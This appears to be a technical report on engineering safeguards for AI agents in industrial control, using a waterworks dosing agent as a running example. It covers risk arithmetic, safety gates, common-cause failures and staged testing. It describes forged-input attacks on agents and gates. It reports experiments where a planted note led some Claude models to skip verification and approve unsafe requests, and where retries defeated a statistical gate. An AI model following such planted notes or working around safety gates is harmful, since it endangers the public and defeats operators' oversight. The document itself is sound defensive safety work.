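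Severity grades have a similar weakness. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 36 graded the severity of harms. Only 14 of those 36 gave a principled reason for their grades.

In *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) trace a failure step by step, for instance from a corrupted sensor reading through a delayed calculation to a warehouse robot's unsafe movement. They score the risk by multiplying the threat's frequency, reachability, exploitability, severity and potential to spread, then dividing by the effectiveness of the controls. The robot's score is 2,563,283. It has no unit, and they say it is only good for comparison.

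K is the probability of catastrophe without the controls divided by the probability with them. For the robot, the controls cut the chance of catastrophe within three-quarters of a second from about 77% to 51%, so K is about 1.5. Engineers rate automatic trips by the same kind of ratio and expect far more than 1.5.

### A tolerable frequency and layers of protection

Process engineers first ask how often a harm could occur and still be acceptable. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, classes some risks as unacceptable, some as broadly acceptable, and those in between as tolerable only if the owner has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable.

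Suppose the waterworks decides that an error by the agent may send over-dosed water to homes at most once in 100,000 years, or 0.00001 times a year. No one can observe a single waterworks for long enough to check this, but a country with 1,000 such waterworks should expect one such event a century. Engineers cannot calculate the limit, because it depends on how much risk society will accept, so the owner should agree on it with the drinking-water regulator. Overdoses from other causes, such as a broken pump, need a separate limit.

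The engineers then use layers of protection analysis. They estimate how often something goes wrong, list the protection layers that could stop it, and give each layer a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not work when needed. Multiplying gives the frequency of harm:

frequency of harm = frequency of the initiating event × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ …

*SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) calls the method semi-quantitative because strict rules keep it simple. The paper says the layers must be independent of one another and of the initiating event. Where they are not, engineers need a more laborious method such as a fault tree, which maps the combinations of failures that lead to the accident.

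Other rules limit how much an owner may claim for a layer. For an operator, HSE's *Control systems* accepts a failure probability below the usual 0.1 only after exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and never below 0.01. The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003; a second followed in 2016) limits an owner to claiming less than a tenfold risk reduction for an ordinary control system, which engineers usually round to a failure probability of 0.1.

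To claim more, the owner needs a protective function with a safety integrity level. The table gives the ranges from a guide by PR electronics, which makes instruments for process plants. The last column converts the hourly rates into years.

| Level | Acts rarely: probability of failure on demand | Acts often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour | One dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
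| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

HSE draws the line between "rarely" and "often" at one demand a year. IEC advises process plants to avoid SIL 4 where they reasonably can, because it is hard to achieve and maintain. It suggests they consider making the process safer or adding another layer of protection.

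The agent could not meet the target alone, because it would have to write fewer than one harmful set-point in 876 million, which is about the strictest end of SIL 4. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on railways, contrasts such rates with the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for. The comparison is rough, since many wrong answers are harmless and accuracy is measured per answer, not per hour. But if only one error in a thousand were dangerous, an agent with 99% accuracy would still write one harmful set-point in every 100,000, thousands of times the allowed rate.

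### The waterworks sum

Now suppose an operator approves every dose, the control system rejects doses outside the operating limits, and a separate trip stops the pump at high pH. The figures are illustrative.

| Step | Assumption | Events left per year |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes a harmful set-point | 1 in 10,000 of 8,760 | 0.88 |
| The operator approves it | 0.1 | 0.088 |
| The limit check lets it through | 0.1 | 0.0088 |
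| The trip fails | 0.001 | 0.0000088 |

The result is one event in about 114,000 years, just inside the target of 0.00001 a year.

An engineer would usually work backwards from the target to find how reliable the trip must be. Before the trip acts, 0.0088 events a year remain, so the trip would meet the target if its failure probability were about 0.0011 or less, which is at the most reliable end of SIL 2. A trip from the middle of the SIL 2 range, with a failure probability of 0.005, would miss the target more than fourfold, so a SIL 2 rating alone does not show that a trip is adequate. The failure probability of 0.1 assumed for the operator is also optimistic. With the approver who caught 70% of harmful requests, the result would rise to 0.000026 events a year.

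The frequency of harmful set-points is the least certain figure. The next table changes it and leaves the three layers alone.

| Harmful set-points | Per year | Over-dosed water reaches homes | Against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.088 | Once in 1.1 million years | 11 times better |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.88 | Once in 114,000 years | Just inside |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.8 | Once in 11,400 years | 9 times worse |
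| 1 in 100 | 88 | Once in 1,140 years | 88 times worse |

If the agent errs ten times as often as the owner guessed, the trip has to be ten times as reliable to keep the risk the same. That means moving from SIL 2 to the better end of SIL 3, which usually requires duplicate sensors and valves.

### Separating the error from its consequences

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a formula with the same structure for any AI system that takes consequential actions:

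expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the AI fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that the failure leads to harm, given the level of automation A, and E[S | H] is the average size of the loss when harm occurs. At the waterworks, P(F) is 0.0001 for each of the agent's decisions, and the three layers together reduce P(H | F, A) to 0.00001. Over the agent's 8,760 annual decisions, the expected frequency is again 0.0000088 harmful events a year.

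Srivastava and Sah rate the level of automation from 0 to 1. They grade who makes the decision, how hard it is for people to override it, and how slowly people detect a failure, and use the highest of the three grades. They argue that P(H | F, A) is in effect the chance that someone or something carries out the bad output. An owner can influence that chance directly by requiring approvals, detecting failures faster and having a way to stop the system.

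In one example, a lender's AI decides 1,000 credit applications a month and fails on 3% of them, and each failure that gets through costs $50,000. If 85% of the failures get through, the lender loses $1,275,000 a month. If human reviewers let only 15% through, it loses $225,000 with the same model. Developers tend to spend on making the model more accurate, but the example shows that spending the same money on checks may prevent more harm.

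The weakest part is the link between the automation level, A, and the probability of harm. The paper gives no measured curve and leaves the empirical work to others. It treats an automation level of 0.9 as a 0.85 probability of harm in the credit example and a 0.9 probability in the Knight Capital example. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 through a software error. From that single loss, Srivastava and Sah calculate that the deployment had a 98% chance of failing, but one loss cannot show how likely it was beforehand.

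They also assume that P(F) does not depend on automation, but acknowledge that this may be false. At the waterworks, technicians may write their notes more carefully if they know an operator reads every one than if they think only software will.

Including the size of the loss in the estimate lets an owner compare different kinds of risk, but it can lead to a different decision from the engineers' target. Suppose an overdose would cost $50 million. The expected loss is $438 a year with all the layers in place and $4,380 without the operator's approval. Approving every dose takes 146 hours a year, which costs $5,840 at $40 an hour, so an owner who only minimised total cost would drop the approval. Over-dosed water would then reach homes about nine times as often as the target allows. The target is a limit that applies regardless of the savings from exceeding it. Within that limit, IEC describes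 a principle common to many countries, under which owners keep reducing risk until the cost becomes disproportionate to the improvement.

### Why the first figure is the weakest

All these calculations depend on the rate at which the agent writes harmful set-points. In a joint paper on AI, the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024) wrote, according to MeriTalk, that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component" within a system.

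The trip's 0.001 has much better support. Valves stick and sensors wear out more or less at random, so a large number of similar valves fail at a steady average rate, and engineers can test the trip on a schedule. By contrast, when a language model misreads a certain phrase in a technician's note, the fault is what IEC calls a systematic failure, which has a definite cause and disappears only when someone changes the design, the procedure or the documentation. IEC adds that people usually cannot quantify how well a system avoids such failures. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* argues that methods built on random failure also distract people from the design faults that cause the problems.

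There is still a defensible way to calculate a failure rate. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) examines software that recognises signs in camera images for an emergency braking system. The software always gives the same answer to the same image, but the images arrive at random, so its misses can look random too. The failure probability is then the long-run share of images the software gets wrong.

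The dosing agent's guess could come from similar reasoning. Yu and colleagues recommend multiplying the failure rate in tests by how often the tested situation comes up in use. If the agent mishandles 2% of ambiguous notes, and one dosing decision in 200 involves such a note, it writes one harmful set-point in every 10,000 decisions. This rate depends on the notes as well as the agent, so if a new contractor writes twice as many ambiguous notes, it doubles even if the software stays the same.

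Language model agents add another source of variation, because they can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models released up to mid-2026 the same tasks five times each, with the adjustable randomness switched off where possible. They scored each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five. Scores were low across all the models. Many also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing the meaning. The tasks were customer service and general research, not plant operation, so the results are better evidence of the kind of variation to expect on a dosing line than of its size.

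Errors can also come in clusters. If the agent misreads a note and repeats the mistake every hour for a day, it produces 24 harmful set-points. If all errors came in clusters like this, an average of 0.88 harmful set-points a year would mean one bad day about every 27 years, and a year-long trial would pass without an error 96% of the time. An agent ten times worse would also have an error-free year about 70% of the time, so a clean trial does little to distinguish the two. Clustering may reduce the number of separate overdoses, since one trip can end the whole episode, but it makes the error rate harder for the owner to estimate.

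An agent's average failure rate does not predict how often it will fail under attack, because an attacker who forges maintenance notes can choose inputs that make it fail and can keep trying. If one forged note in 20 worked, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeded. The frequency of harm then depends on how many people want to attack the waterworks and can get a note into the system. Rabanser and colleagues leave such attacks out of their measurements.

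Finally, the supplier can replace the model, and the old rate does not carry over to the new version. A more capable version is not always more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and that reliability had improved only slightly over two years of rapid gains in ability.

Engineers' estimates for human operators and ordinary controllers are also rough, but the 0.1 failure probability assigned to an operator is based on decades of industrial experience, and there is a cap on what the owner may claim. Nobody has comparable records for language models that set chemical doses, which is a reason to treat estimates for them more cautiously.

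### Giving the agent no safety credit

A cautious owner leaves the agent off the list of protection layers and counts it in the sum only as a source of demands on the other layers, at a deliberately pessimistic rate. If one set-point in 1,000 is harmful, and the approval and the limit check still have a failure probability of 0.1 each, the trip needs a failure probability of about 0.00011, near the strictest end of SIL 3. If the owner also gives the approver no credit, because the agent's screen would mislead a person in the same way, the trip would need 0.000011, near the strictest end of SIL 4. The waterworks would then need another independent layer or a pump that cannot deliver a dangerous dose.

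A supplier may claim that its agent writes only one harmful set-point in a million, or 10⁻⁶ an hour. If a control system does not meet the safety standard, IEC does not let the owner assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour, so that is the lowest rate the owner can use in the risk estimate. HSE treats a control system as safety-related if the owner relies on a lower rate, and the system then has to meet the requirements for protective equipment. ISO and IEC knew of no adequate methods for meeting those requirements with a technology like a language model.

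The objection is that this wastes real benefit. An agent might notice a faulty probe days before anybody else. The nuclear regulators said that AI could reduce errors and keep workers out of hazardous areas, according to World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector*. If the owner has to buy the same protection with or without the agent, they may decide not to use it, even where it would make the plant safer.

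Rough figures show when the objection would hold at the waterworks. Suppose a faulty probe would mislead the ordinary controller into causing an overdose once in ten years if nothing else intervened, and the agent would prevent eight of every ten such events. The agent would remove 0.08 demands a year but add 0.88. It would reduce the total only if fewer than one in about 110,000 of its set-points were harmful, and the waterworks cannot yet show that its error rate is that low.

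The owner can also benefit from an agent without crediting it with any risk reduction. *OperAItor* (2026) describes a language model that operates a simulated chemical plant. The model may change permitted targets and start equipment, but it cannot override the protective logic. In one test fault, a feed pump stops and a spare is available. An agent that starts the spare in time can save the owner the cost of a shutdown, even though the engineers still size the protection as if nobody would start it.

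Owners can later use operating records to account for good performance in the calculation. IEC requires them to compare the demands on a protective function with the number they assumed during design. If the limit check and the trip act much less often than expected over several years, the owner has evidence for a lower demand rate, though no lower than IEC's minimum. The records would have to cover the same model and similar conditions.

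Engineers still need to analyse the agent even if they give it no credit for reducing risk. In cars, engineers label a part "QM" when ordinary quality management is enough and no safety level applies. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) warns that AI parts with this label often escape rigorous analysis, although their errors can lead to hazards. If engineers at the waterworks skipped this analysis, they would be designing a trip without knowing what kinds of overdose it has to stop.

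## Building protection that does not depend on the agent

If engineers give the dosing agent no credit for safety, whatever prevents an overdose has to work even when the agent is wrong. Control engineers had a design for this problem long before language models. An untrusted component proposes an action, and a safety gate, which is a separate check outside that component, approves or blocks the action before it reaches the equipment. If the gate blocks it, a simple controller that engineers already trust takes over. At the waterworks, the agent would propose a dose, the gate would test it against the operating limits and the state of the plant, and the pump would switch to the fixed dose if the gate blocked the proposal.

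### Simple controllers behind complex ones

The simplex architecture is the best-known form of this design. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program always sorts correctly but cannot prove the same for a fast one. They can still use the fast program if a small, proven checker prevents it from altering the items, tests whether the output is in order, and switches to the slow program when the output is wrong or late. The final output is then always correct, regardless of who wrote the fast program.

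A command to a physical process is harder to check than a sorted list, because engineers often cannot tell whether it is the right command. Sha proposes checking whether the process would still be within its stability margin after the command. If so, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the normal flight controller is complex, and a second controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the second can handle.

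*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller can keep the plant safe from then on. Not every safe state is recoverable. For example, a tank filled to a centimetre below the brim is not overflowing, but it soon will if the inlet valve takes a minute to close. The gate therefore has to hand control to the simple controller before the plant leaves the recoverable states, by a margin that depends on how fast the process can change and how often the gate checks it. If the pH could rise by at most 0.3 in an hour, an hourly gate would have to hand over at least 0.3 below the highest recoverable value.

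The gate can work without information about how the complex component works. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), that component may be a neural network or a human pilot, and a backup controller continuously computes a safe response so that it can take over at once. *ADMITBench* (2026) points to a variant, Black-Box Simplex, for controllers whose internals are unavailable, as is the case with most commercial language models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes simplex the layer that protects a physical system while it runs.

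Sha sets three conditions for the simple part. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt it, it must run on time, and it must work despite every fault the engineers assumed could happen. At the waterworks, the fixed-dose routine should therefore run in the pump's own controller. If it shared a server with the agent, a crash could stop both.

### Safety filters

A simplex gate switches to another controller when it refuses a command. A safety filter instead changes the command by the smallest amount that keeps the process safe. Many filters use a control barrier function, h(x), which engineers choose so that it is positive when the process state x is safe and zero at the edge of safety. Du and Chan give the condition that the filter enforces, which in its simplest form is:

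dh/dt ≥ −α × h(x)

Here dh/dt is how fast h changes under the proposed command, and α is a positive constant. The condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero, so the process can approach the edge without crossing it.

Suppose a tank must not fill above 5 metres, h is 5 minus the level in metres, and α is 0.5 per hour. The level may rise by at most αh metres an hour, which is 1 metre an hour when the level is 3 metres and 0.1 metres an hour when it is 4.8 metres. If an agent asks for an inflow that would raise the level by 0.4 metres an hour when it is at 4.8 metres, the filter reduces the inflow until the rise is 0.1 metres an hour.

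The dosing agent's operating limits are cruder because, during normal running, they allow the same change of dose whether the water is far from dangerous or close to it. But they need no equations, while a barrier function works only if engineers can predict how the process will respond and the sensors show its true state.

### Simulating an action before releasing it

Simple limits are not enough for some actions. Opening a line on a power grid shifts its load onto other lines, so the same command can be harmless at noon and cause an overload at 6 p.m. A gate can handle this by simulating each action before allowing it. Rafy (2026) built such a gate in *TwinGridShield* for language model agents that issue grid commands.

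The agent has no login for the equipment. It can only submit a command to change a generator's output, open a line, cut off part of the load, or do nothing. The gate first checks that the command is well formed. It then applies the command to a copy of the current grid state and calculates the power flow on every line. It releases the command only if the network stays connected, no line or generator exceeds its limit, and the load cut off stays within a set limit. Otherwise, it blocks the command and sends a person or a separately certified controller a list of the limits that the command would have broken.

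Rafy tested the gate on a standard model network with 14 connection points and 20 lines. A random generator proposed the commands instead of a language model. Rafy set it to choose an unsafe command 84% of the time under attack, and it produced 421 unsafe commands in 500 attack trials. Checking only the form of the commands stopped none of them, a filter for suspicious text let 210 through, and TwinGridShield released none.

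The zero is a narrower result than it looks. Rafy used the same grid model and the same line ratings to label commands as unsafe and to check them, so the test shows that the software applies its own rule correctly. Rafy says as much, and treats a second experiment, in which the gate's data were wrong, as the main test:

| Error in the gate's data | Unsafe commands accepted at 5% error | At 10% | At 20% |
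|---|---|---|---|
| Each load differs from its measured value by up to this much | 1.9% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Every line can carry this much less than the records show | 10.2% | 16.9% | 30.1% |

Errors in the loads partly cancel out because some are too high and others too low, but ratings that are all too optimistic push every decision the same way. The gate never refused a safe command in these tests, so operators would have had no hint from its refusals that the ratings were wrong.

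The calculation also leaves out voltage limits, cascading failures, and sequences of commands that are safe individually but not together. Because Rafy invented the line ratings to make the limits matter, the percentages illustrate how sensitive such a gate is but do not predict results on a real grid.

### Guarantees that hold for any agent

Suppliers replace their models often, so a gate would be most useful if the plant's owner could accept a new model without repeating the safety analysis. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when this is possible. They prove that, whatever the agent does, the probability of breaking the safety limits over a given period is at most the sum of three parts:

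- the probability that the gate's estimate of the plant's state is wrong at some point
- the probability, added up over all decisions, that the gate's own calculation lets a bad action through
- the probability that the fallback, or the analysis behind it, fails

None of these depends on the agent. A worse agent makes the gate refuse more often, but does not raise the bound.

The proof requires that the agent has no other route to the equipment. The gate also must not relax its check because of anything the agent tells it. For example, a rule that skips the check when the agent reports high confidence would let a faulty agent through whenever it was confidently wrong.

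Retries are a less obvious problem, and they work like an attacker's repeated attempts with forged notes. Suppose a gate uses a statistical test that wrongly passes 5% of harmful actions, and the agent tries a slightly different action after each refusal. If the errors are independent, Wan and colleagues calculate a 40% chance that a harmful action gets through within ten tries. This can happen even if the agent intends no harm, because agents normally try again after a refusal. A limit of three tries would hold the chance to 14%. Wan and colleagues recommend instead that the gate use a fixed calculation to work out the whole set of safe actions before it looks at any proposal, so that repeated attempts gain nothing.

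The guarantee is hard to meet because it must hold even for the worst possible agent, one that exploits every mistake the gate makes. If the gate had a 1 in 1,000 chance of misjudging each of the dosing agent's decisions, those chances would add up to 8.76 over a year, and a bound above 1 guarantees nothing. To meet the waterworks' target through this guarantee alone, the gate would have to be as reliable as an unprotected agent would need to be. An owner with an ordinary gate still depends on the agent rarely proposing something harmful.

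### When the gate shares the agent's data

A gate can also fail because its information is wrong in the same way as the agent's. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested this on a simulated feeder, the part of a grid that carries power from a substation to local customers, with 123 connection points and 26 solar installations. Operators sometimes limit how much power such installations export, because too much raises the voltage. Xia created 1,654 requests from groups of installations to export more. A request was unsafe if it would leave the voltage more than 5% above its nominal value, and all the requests were close to that limit. The gates had no access to the true state of the grid.

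The ordinary gate estimated the state of the grid from the same data the agent used, ran standard tests for bad data, and simulated the request. With correct data, it approved 3% of unsafe requests and refused 3% of safe ones. Xia then simulated an attacker who falsified the readings from the solar installations but kept them looking consistent with the other data. The table shows how several gates performed. Xia measured the refusals of safe requests with correct data.

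| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under falsified readings | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with tests for bad data | 95% | 3% |
| Same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Same, after asking the falsified source again | 94% | 3% |
| Independent meters, compared with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Independent meters, used to recalculate the voltage | 3.2% | 21% |
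| Same, followed by a small trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

A stricter margin helped little, because the attacker could make requests that fell just inside it. The best gate read four customers' smart meters, which the attacker could not alter. It added the voltage rise predicted by the simulation to each reading and refused the request if any total exceeded the limit. It chose the four meters where the request would raise the voltage most. When Xia had the gate choose the meters with the highest estimated voltage, which the attacker could influence, unsafe approvals rose from 3.2% to 15%.

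How the gate used the readings mattered as much as their source. Xia also tried adding the same four readings to the data behind the grid estimate, where the false readings outweighed them. With both gates tuned to refuse about the same share of safe requests, the gate that relied on this estimate approved 32% of unsafe ones, compared with 8% for the gate that checked the voltage directly.

But the best gate also refused 22% of the safe requests, which were all chosen to fall within 1% of the limit. Refusals were concentrated closest to the limit. Without the trial step, the gate refused 56% of the safe requests within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those more than 0.75% away. Xia suggests using the extra check only for requests with a small predicted margin and sending refusals to an operator. On-demand meter readings take minutes, which is acceptable for a solar export request but far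 too slow for a protective trip.

The 3.1% also holds only if the attacker does not know about the better gate. When Xia designed attacks for each gate, the first round got 87% of unsafe requests through the best one. The gate's prediction of the voltage rise still relied partly on what the installations reported, so the attacker could distort it. Xia changed the prediction to start from the limits the operator had set. Adapted attacks then got 20% through, compared with 78% for the version that added the meter readings to the estimate. The attacker tried only a fixed set of methods, so a more inventive attacker might get more than 20% through.

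Honest mistakes in the records were harder to guard against. Most grids use three wires, called phases, and a record may show an installation on the wrong one. In these cases the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests, and the best gate still approved 12%. The meters were not a fully independent check, because the same records show which phase each meter measures. The trial step helped because it tested the physical grid. The gate released a quarter or half of the request and compared the voltage change with the predicted one.

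### Would an agent use the gate by choice?

In November 2026, Xia put language models from Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family in the agent's place. The models could read the independent meters but did not have to, and nothing checked their decisions. They did better than Xia had expected, reading the meters in 89 to 100% of episodes. Across 174 unsafe requests with falsified readings, none of their decisions broke the voltage limit.

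This caution was easy to undermine. When Xia added a note to the data stating that verification was not required, the smallest model, Haiku, approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places. The largest model, Opus, ignored the note. The external gate, applied to the same decisions, blocked all the violations the note had caused.

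Xia then gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate itself as a tool. When its use was optional, Haiku used it in 93% of episodes and Sonnet in 100%. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations, because they came from requests that the gate had checked and wrongly passed, mostly due to phase errors. For a well-behaved agent, a better gate would help more than a stricter rule about using it.

That is a weak reason to leave the choice to the agent. Xia also ran a simple script that never consulted the gate. All 52 of its unsafe requests under falsified readings broke the limit when the gate was optional, and none did when it was compulsory. The owner cannot know in advance whether the next version of a model will behave like Sonnet or like the script. Making the gate compulsory reduced the share of safely available power that the two models released by only 2 to 5 percentage points. The evidence comes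 from one feeder, one family of models and 50 cases for each condition.

### One fault that defeats several layers

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single fault defeats several protection layers at once. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* defines it as two or more items failing within a specified time because of a shared cause, so that the system may not do its job. Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities, as in the waterworks calculation, assumes that no such cause exists.

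Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of the Large Hadron Collider at the CERN laboratory, gives a formula for two barriers that share a weakness:

probability that both fail = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂

Here c is the probability that the shared cause defeats both barriers, and q₁ and q₂ are their separate failure probabilities. Suppose a plant has two trips that each fail once in 100 demands. If they were independent, both would fail once in 10,000 demands. If one demand in 1,000 meets a fault that defeats both, they fail together about 11 times in 10,000, so the second trip adds much less protection than it would if the two were independent.

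Safety engineers have typical figures for such shared causes. According to exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*, IEC 61508 puts the common-cause share of failures at 1 to 10% for field equipment such as sensors and valves, and at 0.5 to 5% for programmable electronics. The calculation tool from exida, a safety consultancy, assumes 10% unless the engineer changes it. These figures apply to sets of duplicate equipment, and nobody has a comparable figure for a language model and the gate that checks it.

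In the waterworks calculation, the risk looked comfortably low, with one overdose reaching homes about every 114,000 years. But suppose a tenth of the harmful doses happen because a pH probe reads too low. The agent then concludes that the water is too acidic and raises the dose. The limit check and the trip use the same reading, so the plant state appears normal to the check and the trip does not act, which leaves only the approver to stop the dose.

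| Source of the harmful dose | Harmful doses a year | Layers that still work | Overdoses reaching homes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bad reading | 0.088 | Approver (fails 1 time in 10) | 0.0088 |
| Anything else | 0.79 | Approver, limit check and trip | 0.0000079 |
| Total | 0.88 | | 0.0088 |

The result is one overdose in about 114 years, nearly 900 times the target rate. The nine-tenths of harmful doses with causes other than the shared reading add almost nothing to the total. While the trip depends on the same probe, eliminating all its other failures would reduce the total by less than 0.1%. To meet the target with the other figures unchanged, the shared reading could cause no more than about one in 70,000 harmful doses.

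The approver may also not be a reliable last layer of protection, because the approval screen may show the same low pH reading. If the approver always agreed with the agent, over-dosed water would reach homes about once every 11 years.

### Rules for keeping the protection independent

The trip and the gate need measurements that the agent's data cannot affect. At the waterworks, the trip should have its own pH probe, preferably of a different make. The two probes should also be maintained separately, because they can share a fault if one technician calibrates both with the same stale solution. IEC 61511 allows the ordinary controls to share a device with the trip if the owner can show that a failure of those controls would not compromise the trip. Sharing a probe would be hard to justify when an agent sets doses from pH readings. Where AI changes control logic, CISA and its partners suggest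 alternative sensor readings as one way to give people a point to intervene.

A wrong record can cause both the agent and the gate to fail, just as a faulty shared sensor can. If a delivery of sodium hydroxide is twice as strong as the plant's database shows, the agent would propose a dose that puts twice the intended amount of alkali in the water, and the gate would approve it. The gate should take its limits, chemical strengths and equipment ratings from a copy that the agent cannot edit, and someone should check that copy against the labels in the chemical store. A trip that measures the pH of the finished water would catch this error without using any records.

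*GURU* (2026), which describes a system of agents for safety-critical engineering, reports that identical copies of a program in nuclear control systems all contain the same faults, and that the established defence is to use different designs. Xia cites an older experiment in which separately written programs failed together more often than independence would predict. A second language model is therefore a poor gate for the first, since both read the same ambiguous note and probably learned from much of the same text. A short program that compares numbers avoids misreading the note because it does not use the note as input.

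The last line of protection should not depend on the network or any of the agent's software. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends interlocks and emergency stops that keep working if the model, the network or the software that coordinates the agent fails. Sakharov describes a safety system in ATLAS, one of the detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, that can force the equipment into a safe state independently of the routine controls. The waterworks could wire its pH trip directly to the pump's power supply and let people change the trip's setting only with a key at the panel.

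The agent should also have only the access its job requires. In Rafy's design, it has no login for the equipment. An owner can use the same approach to meet Wan and colleagues' requirement that there be no way around the gate. At the waterworks, only the gate would be able to write the set-point, and the agent could not change the gate's limits or the trip setting. The engineers should look for forgotten routes to the pump, such as a supplier's remote maintenance link.

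Finally, operators have to know how to run the plant after the gate blocks a command from the agent. CISA and its partners ask owners to update their existing safety procedures to cover how an AI system can fail and how to bypass or replace it. The fallback at the waterworks is untested if nobody has run the pump at its fixed dose since the agent was installed.

### Where gates fail

Every gate described so far predicts what an action will do, but nobody can predict the effects of some actions well enough. For example, an agent told to save chemical might keep doses so low that the pipes slowly corrode, and a gate that looks only a few hours ahead would approve each dose. An extra rule, such as a minimum average dose over a month, would catch this error, but engineers can write that rule only because they already know that low doses cause corrosion.

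Engineers can also be wrong about processes they have studied closely. In 2008 an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. Sakharov notes that the flow was much larger than the worst credible case in an earlier risk analysis.

Sometimes the model of the process is good, but the sensors cannot show which of two states the plant is in. Suppose the pH reading is 7.2. If it is correct, a higher dose is right, but if the probe is reading low, the same dose is harmful. Wan and colleagues prove that for any gate:

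a + b + d ≥ 1

Here a is the probability that the gate allows the dose when it is harmful, and b is the probability that it refuses the dose when it is right. The third term, d, measures how well the gate's data distinguish the two states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If d is 0, a gate that allows the harmful dose at most 1% of the time must refuse the right one at least 99% of the time. Better software cannot remove this limit, but the engineers can add a sensor that tells the two states apart, show in advance that the dangerous state cannot occur, choose a dose that is safe in both, or fall back to conventional control.

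A fallback only works if the system has a safe state to return to. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the simple controller typically halts the system or applies classical control. An aircraft cannot halt in flight. The waterworks can stop its dosing pump for an afternoon, but stopping the water supply is more serious because homes and fire hydrants depend on it.

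Some jobs also have no older controller to fall back on, because the owner bought the agent for work that no simple controller could do. A gate can block the agent's bad commands, but no trustworthy controller can take over afterwards. For these jobs, the agent should recommend actions to operators who can run the process themselves.

The waterworks can also lose its safe state through delay, once over-dosed water has reached homes. A storage tank between the dosing point and the town would give the trip time to act before the water left the works. Sakharov points out that some failures happen too fast for any active response and need passive protection, which works without detecting anything. At the waterworks, this could be a smaller pump. If the pump can deliver at most 15 kilograms of sodium hydroxide an hour, the dose cannot exceed 15 milligrams per litre at a flow of a million litres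 an hour, whatever number the agent writes. But at half that flow the same pump could reach 30 milligrams per litre, so engineers have to size it for the lowest flow at which it will run.

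## Testing the agent before it controls anything real

A trip and a gate can protect the town only if the agent sends them no more harmful set-points than the engineers planned for. So far the waterworks has assumed a rate of one harmful set-point in 10,000. Testing can replace that assumption with evidence and reveal failures that the hazard analysis missed. The agent should begin with recorded data and move in steps toward controlling the pump, so that its early mistakes cannot affect the town's water.

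CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to start on infrastructure built for testing, where a rough model of the plant lets them repeat tests quickly. As the system matures, owners should move to more realistic non-production systems that include real control hardware. The system should enter production only after "sufficient" testing there, and testing should continue after that. The agencies do not say how many trials are sufficient. Their testing advice also omits a stage in which the agent runs beside the operators without acting, which is the safest way to see how it handles a plant's live data.

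### Five stages

The waterworks could add that stage, and one that uses recorded data, to the agencies' sequence. The conditions in the last column are illustrative.

| Stage | What the agent works with | What the stage cannot show | Needed before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline replay | Past readings and notes | How the water would have responded to the agent's doses | No harmful set-point in 3,000 past hours |
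| Simulation | A computer model of the dosing line | Anything the model leaves out | A safe dose or a return to conventional control in each of 300 simulated faults |
| Hardware in the loop | The real pump controller, gate and trip, wired to a simulated process | How real water, notes and people behave | The gate refuses every forbidden command, late commands expire, and the fixed dose takes over when someone unplugs the agent's server |
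| Shadow running | Live readings and notes, while conventional control sets the dose | How the water would respond to the agent's doses | No harmful set-point in 3,000 hours, and an explanation for every large disagreement with the dose in use |
| Limited live control | The real pump, in a narrow range, on day shifts | Conditions that did not occur during the trial | No demand on the trip caused by the agent before the owner widens the limits |

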